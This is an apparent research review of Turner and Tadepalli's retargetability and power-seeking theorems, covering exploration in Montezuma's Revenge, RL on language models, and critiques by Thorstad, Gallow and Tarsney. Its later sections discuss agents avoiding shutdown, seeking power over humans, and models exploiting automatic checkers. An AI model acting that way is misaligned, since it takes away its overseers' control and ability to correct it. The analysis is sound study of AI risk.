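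The closest experiment to the one they describe used a different algorithm. In *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) first trained an agent to explore the game for 200 million steps without reward. The agent learned to seek combinations of situations and actions it had rarely tried. They then recorded 100 million steps of its behaviour and used a second algorithm to learn policies from the recording alone.

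The researchers tried two sparse rewards, one for passing through Room 3 and one for passing through Room 7. The first room has only one key, so the agent had to choose which door to open. It opened a different door for each reward and reached the right room both times. The researchers collected all the experience before choosing the reward, so the change in behaviour must have come from the reward, not from a difference in exploration.

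This is direct but limited evidence that a reward can redirect a good explorer in Montezuma's Revenge. Both rewards required leaving the first room, so the experiment didn't test whether a reward could keep the explorer there. The published map also shows only one path for each reward.

As with Rainbow, better exploration was enough to make the second algorithm succeed. Zhang and colleagues changed the exploration method while keeping the algorithm and the ordinary score the same. Policies learned from recordings of random actions scored 0, compared with 4,740 for recordings made with random network distillation and 8,100 for recordings made with the team's own agent.

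### How to measure retargetability directly

A direct test needs rewards that an agent can't accumulate. One way is to base the reward on where Joe is at the end of the episode, since he can be in only one place. Researchers could choose four places, one in the first room and three in other rooms at different distances. They would assign rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 to these places in all 24 possible ways, and give no reward for finishing anywhere else.

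The number of arrangements under which the agent stays would then show how retargetable the algorithm is. If it reliably reaches the best-rewarded place it has discovered, the results should be as follows:

| Places discovered outside the first room | Arrangements that favour staying | Arrangements that favour leaving | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0 | not retargetable |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
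| 3 | 6 | 18 | 3 |

If Turner and Tadepalli's argument is right, DQN will be in the top row and better explorers will be further down. In this test, unlike the one with item weights, a perfect optimizer would sometimes stay, so the swaps could change its choice.

The researchers could check whether an agent has left the room by reading the room number from the game's memory, as Bellemare and colleagues did, without showing it to the agent. They would need to turn off the ordinary score, because its points for keys and doors would lead the agent out of the first room whatever reward they chose. Episodes would also have to be long enough for the agent to reach all four places. If each step is a single frame, 1,000 steps last only about 17 seconds at 60 frames a second.

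The algorithm's settings should stay the same for all 24 arrangements. This includes how Go-Explore groups screens, which its designers adjusted for different targets in the robot-arm experiment. To test whether exploration itself makes an algorithm more retargetable, the researchers should change only how the learner explores, as in the Rainbow comparison.

Training ten agents on each arrangement for 200 million frames would take 48 billion frames per algorithm, which is a lot but less than Agent57 used on its slowest game. Zhang and colleagues' method would need fewer frames, since one recording can serve for all 24 arrangements. The researchers would still need to repeat the exploration several times, because a place missing from one recording would be missing for every reward.

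They should report the worst result as well as the average, because the definition requires a swap to work on every setting that favours staying. Zhang and colleagues did this in a simpler environment, a series of small rooms connected by doors, where they rewarded the agent for randomly chosen goals. With 8,000 recorded steps, their method achieved 87 per cent of the best possible reward on its worst goal. A version that tried to visit all situations evenly, regardless of which actions it took there, achieved 41 per cent.

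An algorithm with a very high score on Montezuma's Revenge could still do badly on this test. If it depends on the points for keys and doors to guide its exploration, it might find only one of the three distant places once those points are gone. It would then stay in the first room under half of the arrangements.

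## Whether the reward steers the training of today's language models

The agents in Turner and Tadepalli's examples start by acting at random, whereas most leading AI systems now start as language models. A company first trains a model to predict human-written text, a stage called pretraining, and then improves it by reinforcement learning. Pretraining gives the model sensible behaviour before it receives any reward, so it may find outcomes that a random agent would never reach. But a model with strong habits might also reach similar outcomes whatever the reward.

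### How the training works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. A model working as an agent can also use tools such as a search engine, and the results are added to the text.

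Much of the research uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, for example by running tests on computer code. A popular algorithm called GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives each one a score, its advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. For an agent, it does the same with whole sequences of actions.

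If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the reward then gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem when success is rare:

| Model's success rate on a question | Chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones | Average number of groups needed to get such a mixture |
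|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

### What pretraining changes

In the earlier task with 20 choices among five actions, a random agent succeeds about once in 95 trillion attempts. If pretraining has taught a model to make each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts, and the first group of eight attempts will probably include a success. But if the task has 200 choices, the same model succeeds only about once in 1.4 billion attempts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in reasoning tasks, where the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the solution's length.

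For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues pretrained a small model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to each copy. A copy trained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2 to 18 per cent on school maths problems, although some runs from early copies failed to improve. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size. Sampling more answers per question didn't change the final result. How much the reward could improve the model thus depended heavily on the pretraining data.

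A standard way to get a model to try a wider range of behavior is to add a bonus for spreading probability more evenly over the possible actions. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this bonus does little for language models and sometimes harms them, because most of the tokens in a large vocabulary make no sense at any given point, and the errors add up over a long answer.

### Does training add abilities?

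If reinforcement learning only makes a model repeat its best existing behaviour more often, a designer can't use it to produce new behaviour. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is so in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each question. They measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a question once in 100 attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 per cent with one attempt and 92 per cent with 256.

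One study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images, counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training questions solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

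Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school maths questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. With each of six popular algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was about 43 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of questions the model could solve. In these experiments, a better starting model would have helped more than switching between these algorithms.

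Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that the training had been too short and had focused on subjects the base models already knew well. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. They penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy, but updated that copy from time to time so that the model could keep changing. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues describe and retest ProRL's models.

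The retest partly supports both sides. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside maths, but lost 175 that the base model could solve. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the first version solved 96 per cent of the questions with one attempt and the base model solved 12 per cent, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including another graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

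Bansal and colleagues blame the loss of range on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when they skipped this stage, but pass@32 fell during reinforcement learning when they included it. This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose maths models had also skipped fine-tuning. But Yue and colleagues allowed up to hundreds of attempts, and base models may need more than 32 to match the trained models.

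Training that only makes rewarded behaviour more frequent can still be retargeted, even if the range of possible results is narrow. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 10 per cent of its attempts and by drawing a diagram in another 10 per cent. Training can produce a model that uses algebra or one that draws diagrams, depending on which the designer rewards. The trained model may no longer solve some questions that the base model could, but this loss is less serious because a designer who wants a different result can go back to the base model and start again.

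### Tasks with many steps

The evidence is more favourable to reinforcement learning when a model acts as an agent. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model that could search a small collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 out of 100 and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. On maths problems without search, which were not in the training, both solved 84.

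The trained agent gained five of the sequential questions and lost one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22 per cent of the time. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions is more convincing. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the agent trained to imitate expert searches missed, and missed one that the other agent solved.

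Other studies of agents also found gains. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show everything the base model can do, but *KARL* also reports that the agent solved questions it had previously failed.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained agents kept their lead over untrained ones on four kinds of task as the number of attempts rose. But their individual actions were no better. When the researchers put both models in the same situations, the trained one chose the better action in only 46.8 per cent of cases in a programming task and 42.8 per cent in a simple grid game.

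The trained agents were better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained agent still succeeded in 51.3 per cent of grid games, compared with 38.6 per cent for the base model. In the programming task, the figures were 38.5 and 22.9 per cent. In the example with 20 choices, an agent with a 10 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts. If it learns to recover from half of those mistakes, it succeeds in 36 per cent, even though its first choices are no better.

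Zhu and colleagues found that this advantage shrank when they allowed fewer actions, and sometimes the base model did better. They also found that each of the trained agent's actions was fairly plausible for the base model, although the complete sequences were much less likely. So a reward can lead an agent to a result that the base model hardly ever reaches, by making the agent more reliable at combining steps it already knows.

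### Reaching behaviour the model never samples

Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question to find those at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 questions that the model rarely or never solved, trained it to imitate a teacher's worked solutions, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three maths benchmarks, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Much of the gain came from the teacher, which supplied solutions that the reward could then reinforce.

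Other methods explore by varying what the model is trying to do. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a second model changes a robot's behaviour by rewriting its instructions based on where it fails. This let the robot's controlling model learn tasks at which it initially never succeeded. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) also explores through language and targets tasks that the base model almost never solves. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards a set of answers for being both accurate and varied, which improves pass@k.

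These results mean that the base model's samples don't set a fixed limit on what training can find. But the new methods rely on suggestions from a teacher or on strategies that a language model can generate. They help find an unusual proof or a better way to grasp an object, though they would be little help in finding an arbitrary string of characters that a designer chose to reward.

### Rewards that are random or wrong

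Even within its reach, a model might not follow the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several different rewards and then tested it on 500 maths problems known as MATH-500:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
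| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For a Qwen model, rewarding wrong answers worked almost as well as rewarding correct ones, and even random rewards produced most of the gain. If this were typical, designers would have little control over what reinforcement learning does to a language model. But Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve with random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The Qwen model also did clearly better with correct rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

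The experiment is also a poor test of retargetability. Training rewarded wrong answers to one set of questions, but MATH-500 contains different questions. A model could learn to give all of those wrong answers and still solve the test questions correctly. To find out whether the reward had redirected the model, the researchers would need to count how often it gave the rewarded answers.

### Why random rewards helped

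Shao and colleagues noticed that the Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training, more than 90 per cent contained code, even with random rewards. At the original accuracies, a rise to 90 per cent would have added only about 8 points, so the more frequent use of code explains less than half of the gain from random rewards, unless the answers with code also became more accurate.

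Random rewards can strengthen a model's habits because of clipping in GRPO. In a typical setting, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than 20 per cent in an update, the algorithm ignores any push to move it further in the same direction. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes roughly cancel out within these limits, but beyond them only the push back towards the old probability remains.

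Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. A 20 per cent rise would take it to 1.02, which is impossible, so it can never cross the upper limit and get pushed back down. It can still cross the lower limit and get pushed back up. On average, then, clipping favours what the model already tends to do. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping and says they "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

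Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the Qwen model's training data also included the test questions. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Neither model could do this on a newer set of problems. Learning the answer format also produced part of the gain, since the untrained model did much better without the standard chat template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least do better than the original does with good prompting.

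To rule out memorization, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Exact answers were so rare that the researchers gave partial credit for close ones. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. Performance collapsed when the researchers inverted the reward so that better answers earned less. Inverting the reward is closer to a real swap of rewards than the five rewards in the table above, and the result changed with the reward. It is still an easy test, because a model needs almost no exploration to find wrong answers.

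Memory and clipping don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything useful, and they found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They suggest that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

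Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by training two versions of an OLMo model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The earlier version came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one from shortly after training had moved to a more selective set of texts. When both were trained on answers from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models themselves.

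The largest gains that Mao and colleagues report call for some caution. In one experiment, training with random rewards raised the later version's accuracy from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but this was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers, so the selection adds information that the random rewards lacked.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, concludes that the cause is still unknown because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The exact cause matters less for retargeting than the fact that some behaviour becomes more common under several very different rewards. A designer who wanted to train the Qwen model to stop writing Python would have to work against that tendency. But the five rewards in the table above don't show that the designer would fail, since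 none of them penalised writing Python.

### How far a designer can redirect the training

Reinforcement learning can now train models for many long tasks that an agent starting from random actions could not have learned. Designers can reward correct proofs, working code or successful searches, and a pretrained model will often succeed enough times to learn from those rewards. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models trained on a mix of tasks from a wide range of environments. The reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for one model and $0.9 million for the other, and each batch of training data contained roughly 3 billion tokens. Most of the experiments in this section used much smaller models and budgets, so their negative results are weak evidence about the limits of the largest systems.

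Turner and Tadepalli were therefore right that training would become able to find more distant outcomes. They expected better reinforcement learning algorithms to make this possible, but much of the improvement has come from pretraining. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms on the same starting model and got similar results, while Bansal and colleagues found that better pretraining data made a large difference. Turner and Tadepalli's claim holds up better if "algorithm" includes pretraining.

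The range is widest for behaviour the model already samples occasionally or can build up to through easier successes. It also includes some long sequences that the base model almost never completes, provided the individual steps are familiar. Outside this range, the earlier limit on unreached rewards still applies. Suppose the model has a one in a billion chance of producing some answer in each sample, and training on other rewards doesn't make it more likely. After a million samples, there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that the model has produced it, so a reward for it will almost certainly have no effect.

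The same limit applies to behaviour that designers don't want. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn to exploit an automatic checker if it is too weak to produce an error that fools the checker. This supports Turner and Tadepalli's warning that a weak agent may behave well only because it hasn't discovered other ways to behave.

Pretraining also makes some outcomes much easier to reach than others. If a designer moves the reward from a correct proof to a meaningless string of words, training will probably fail, though the reverse change may well succeed. If so, training is not retargetable over all permutations of the reward. It may still be retargetable over a smaller set of outcomes that the model can reach about equally easily, such as different methods of solving a problem.

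Researchers could measure this class directly. They could choose several behaviours that a base model samples at known rates, say 10, 1 and 0.01 per cent of the time, and assign different rewards to them in every possible order. They could then train a new copy of the model on each ordering and count how often the best-rewarded behaviour becomes the most common. The inverted rewards for arithmetic are a start, but they compare only better and worse answers to the same problems.

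## From retargetability to power-seeking

Theorem 3.6 uses retargetability to draw a conclusion about a majority of reward settings. It compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, whatever they contain, and has no term for power. To reach a conclusion about power-seeking, Turner and Tadepalli also need a definition of power and a reason to think that the outcomes in B require it.

### Power as average attainable value

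They take the definition from Turner and colleagues. An agent has power in a state if it could do well from there under a wide range of reward functions. Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s with reward function R, and let γ be the discount rate, the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. Then

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

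The expectation averages over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't affect. The fraction turns a discounted total into an average per step.

In one of their examples, an agent can enter one of three places and can never leave the one it enters:

- The off state is a single state.
- The left room has two states. The agent can stay in the first, but from the second it must go straight back.
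- The right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In the off state the agent receives the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. In the right room it can settle in the better of two states, and the larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average. In the left room the agent can visit the second state only every other step, so its power from the first state is about 0.58 for a patient agent (one with γ close to 1).

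If an agent can reach any of k states in one step and stay there, its power is k/(k + 1). Nine such states give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99, so each extra option adds less than the one before. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a single move that the agent can undo on the next step changes its power by at most 0.01. For patient agents, the large changes come from steps that are hard to reverse, such as shutdown.

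These figures depend on the range of reward functions. If every function in the range rewarded only the off state, that state would have the most power. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power, so an agent can seek power just by staying switched on.

### From outcome counts to policies

Suppose a robot starts in a room with three charging points and must finish the day at one of them. A master key hangs by the door. With the key, the robot can also reach four other rooms, each with three charging points, and finish there instead. Its reward depends only on where it finishes.

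Let A be the three points in the home room and B the other twelve. B contains four copies of A, because four different swaps each exchange the home room's points with those of one other room and leave the remaining rooms alone. If training reliably produces a robot that goes to the best-rewarded point, each swap turns an arrangement of rewards that favours the home room into one that favours another room. The training process is therefore fourfold retargetable from A to B, and when all the rewards differ, the robot goes to another room under 80 per cent of the arrangements.

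The robot needs the key to reach any of the twelve points in B, so 80 per cent of the arrangements produce a robot that takes the key first, whichever of those points it goes to, although nobody rewarded it for taking the key. By the formula above, the key raises a patient robot's power from 0.75 to about 0.94.

If the other rooms were unlocked, the same majority of robots would still go there, but we would learn nothing about the key from that. If the robots never discovered during training what the key does, they would all stay at home, whatever the rewards.

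The choice that gives an agent more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few with very large gains can raise it. An appendix by Turner and colleagues includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Why the argument needs final outcomes

Rewarding actions instead of final outcomes reverses the majority, as with Joe's first move in Montezuma's Revenge. The robot has four possible first moves, since it can go to any of the three home points or take the key. If training produces a robot that makes the best-rewarded move, it takes the key in only a quarter of the arrangements.

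The key is useful for what the robot can do later, so a robot that optimizes only its present move has no special reason to take it. Similarly, when the discount rate γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward for the next state, and Turner and colleagues point out that it is equally likely to prefer the left room or the right room.

Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying but also less useful. Designers can reward the right actions only if they know what those actions are, and people often want an AI system because they don't know how to get the result themselves. Rewarding a language model when its finished program passes a set of tests is closer to retargetability over final outcomes, since the model chooses the steps.

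### Different destinations, the same preparations

Turner's Minecraft example applies this to a much larger world. In it, well-trained agents tame a horse and head for the Nether. Half of the possible targets within a million blocks of the start are more than 700,000 blocks away. Walking that far would take about 45 hours, but less than six through the Nether, which shortens the distance eightfold. Agents with targets at opposite ends of the map therefore have good reason to start with the same preparations.

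Turner predicted that better training would increase this convergence, making the agents' preparations more alike while their final positions became more varied. Random actions rarely produce such preparations, because few of the possible sequences of actions lead to a horse or the Nether.

Turner suggested that high retargetability in real-world settings, over increasingly long time horizons, would be a "fire alarm" for instrumental convergence. But the same property also makes a training process more commercially valuable. Turner also noted that the real world can't be reset like a simulator, so an agent applying such strategies there would be doing so for the first time.

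Part of this condition already holds, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models for many long tasks. But a long task doesn't always require much power. An agent may take thousands of steps to prove a theorem without needing money or control over its own shutdown. A better warning sign would be that developers can retarget training from one real-world outcome to another, where the agent can reach each outcome only by first gaining resources or access.

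### A count is not a probability

The 80 per cent in the robot example would be a probability only if designers chose rewards at random. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad calls the theorems' neglect of human judgement "designer neutrality".

Turner replies that designers often don't know the consequences of the rewards they choose. If there are many more ways to go wrong than right, they are more likely to have gone wrong. Enough knowledge about the reward would defeat this argument, but designers seldom have knowledge as convenient as in Turner's hypothetical example. There, an agent sees a green pixel exactly when it has sought power, and the reward function is known to give zero whenever that pixel appears.

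On this reply, the count matters only for the part of the result that designers don't control. Suppose they want the robot to stay at home and succeed 95 per cent of the time, and when they fail, they in effect pick an arrangement at random. The robot then takes the key in 80 per cent of the failures, which is 4 per cent of all cases. That could still be too many if the key were dangerous, but the 5 per cent failure rate has to come from evidence about designers, because the theorem doesn't provide it.

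Deliberate choices can also make power-seeking more common than the count implies. A company that wants deliveries to the other rooms will reward robots for going there, and all its successful robots will take the key. Turner expects people will want capable agents to seek power on their behalf. The real frequency could therefore be well above or below 80 per cent.

### Real environments are not symmetrical

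The theorems about copies require exact matches between sets of options, which are rare in the real world. Suppose the master key fails one time in 20, leaving the robot at a random point in its own room. Every trip to another room now carries a risk that staying in its own room doesn't. B no longer contains a copy of A, so the theorems don't apply.

Most arrangements may still favour trying the key despite the risk. If the rewards are the numbers from 1 to 15, a robot that maximizes its expected reward still tries the key in exactly 80 per cent of the arrangements. When the 15 is in another room, trying the key has an expected reward of more than 14.25, while the home room offers at most 14. But the same small risk matters more with other rewards. If 14 points have a reward of 10 and one has a reward of zero, the home room always contains a 10. Staying is then better in a fifth of the arrangements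 and ties with trying the key in the rest.

Turner argues from common sense that approximate versions of the theorem should hold, since a little irregular randomness wouldn't make agents stop trying to survive. Training may also require less symmetry than optimal choice does. If the symmetry holds for the first 50 steps and the agent trains only on those, later differences can't affect the result. These arguments are reasonable but don't prove a theorem, and Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

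### Many possible agents and one real one

Someone who buys a robot wants to know what that robot will do, not what a trillion differently trained robots would have done. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad describes an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to anything else. Most permutations of these values would keep the agent running, but it will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has.

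Thorstad also considers a more charitable reading, on which such an agent is lucky because slightly different training could easily have given it other values. Suppose a person can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and assigns these options the values 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 permutations of these values. Adding more crimes would raise that share, but it wouldn't make a decent person much more likely to commit one.

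A defender can reply that Turner and Tadepalli make a claim about the training process. Before training, nobody knows exactly which policy it will produce, so the range of possible results matters. We trust the decent person because we have long experience of how people turn out, and a new training method has no such record. But this reply also means the count can't settle the question. To find out whether shutdown-seeking values were a lucky result, we need to know how reliably training instils them.

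*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* narrows the range of alternatives. It keeps the rewards for situations that occurred in training and permutes only those for new situations, so every alternative is consistent with what the agent experienced. This narrower range is more relevant to a single agent, but the paper still treats how the agent generalises as largely random.

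### Power over outcomes and power over people

When Panama Joe leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, he can reach more endings, but he doesn't take anything away from anyone. As Thorstad points out, an agent could seek power in this technical sense for harmless or generous aims, such as drinking green tea, saving the whales or helping humanity. Turner and colleagues agree that there is no formal understanding yet of when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

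Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, shows in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that several agents can even have complete power over the same thing. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each of them can bring about any possible order. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and refuse to give way.

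An off switch is a clear example of such a contest. If an agent can prevent its designers from switching it off, they have lost some control over it. This links the technical definition to a real but limited loss of human power, because an agent would have to do much more than resist shutdown to control humanity.

### What a catastrophe would require

Thorstad examines that gap by separating three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents would therefore pursue it. The third, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money is useful for almost anything, and most people try to earn some, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. The usual argument for an AI catastrophe needs the third claim, but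 Thorstad contends that the theorems don't establish it.

The 2024 version of the paper raises five challenges, including designer neutrality, discussed above, and "premise shifting", in which the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument depends on. For example, the theorems may show that an agent would avoid shutdown. That would explain why people might be unable to stop a dangerous agent, but not why the agent would be dangerous.

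The "wise fool" problem is that agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. The related "amorality" challenge is that the theorems are about agents with little moral understanding or motivation. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad describes asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. The answer is good evidence of moral understanding but weaker evidence of moral motivation, since a language model can describe the right action without taking it. Thorstad accepts that superintelligent agents might lack moral motivation, but says this would need an argument.

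The remaining challenge, "threat durability", is that a simple design change might remove the threat. Thorstad's example replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. Once there, the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Suppose 99 final outcomes require the agent to keep working and one is shutdown. If training reliably achieves the best-rewarded outcome, 99 per cent of the ways of arranging the rewards among these outcomes keep the agent working. If the designers replace shutdown with 901 dream states, the figure falls to 9.9 per cent.

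If the count is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make agents safe by adding dream states. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much the same, then counting states was not a good way to predict that agents would avoid shutdown. The best answer is probably to count only the differences that real reward functions track. Designers care about what a working system does and seldom about what it dreams, so this could restore the result that most reward functions favour staying on. But the argument would then depend on what designers care about, so it would no longer be neutral between designers.

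The 2026 paper keeps the challenges of premise shifting and threat durability and adds a third, the objection about permuted values. In the earlier version, Thorstad also responds to Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that advanced training would give agents different internal goals for different rewards. Thorstad says this speculation goes well beyond the formal results and needs its own detailed argument.

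### What random goals would predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sets aside how designers choose rewards and supposes that an agent's desires are random. The agent, Sia, is superintelligent and perfectly rational. In a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. When Sia has more options or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases.

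The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with a predictable result may be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, while the value of an uncertain action is an average over many possible results and tends to be mediocre. The predictable action is therefore more often the best of several options, and also more often the worst. This bias gives little support to the usual list of instrumental goals. For example, Sia can't easily predict what she will do after improving her own intelligence, so the bias may count against improving it.

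Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever prize she now prefers. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she is more likely than not to keep them. If every ranking of the three possible results is equally likely, the probability that she keeps them is two thirds.

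The third bias, towards actions that lead to more choices, is closest to Turner's argument. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day for ten days, and can either take it and stop or wait for the next one. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to the other nine, so she waits 90 per cent of the time.

But the option that leaves more choices open isn't always safer. Gallow imagines that Sia can either choose a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play.

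Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone picking a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither. This is a fair warning about small biases, but some are large, as in the 90 per cent of cases where Sia waits for another prize. The size of the bias depends on how many outcomes a particular step can lead to, and the roulette example shows that this step doesn't have to help the agent survive.

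Tarsney also starts from random goals but finds more truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* represents each option as a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and compares positions by the lotteries they make available. It defines four ways in which one position can offer more power than another:

| The more powerful position offers | An agent with random goals |
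|---|---|
| every lottery the other does, and more | is more likely to choose it |
| more than the other in every direction | is almost certain to choose it |
| a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | is at least as likely to choose it |
| more than a relabelled copy in every direction | is more likely to choose it |

"In every direction" means the agent can improve on any lottery in the weaker position, whatever its goals are. It would even accept a small risk to reach the stronger position. Real choices rarely fit the first two rows, because most actions open some possibilities and close off others.

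Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can both compare every pair of positions and predict choices in this way. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving each of the others with a chance of about 8 per cent. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other nine prefers the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25 per cent rather than about 11 per cent. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position an agent with random goals is more likely to choose.

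This problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position serves any set of goals better, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, unless they would have to give up a lot to seek it or already expect to do very well. In a world with many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and requires large sacrifices, the thesis may predict very little. Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, but notes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

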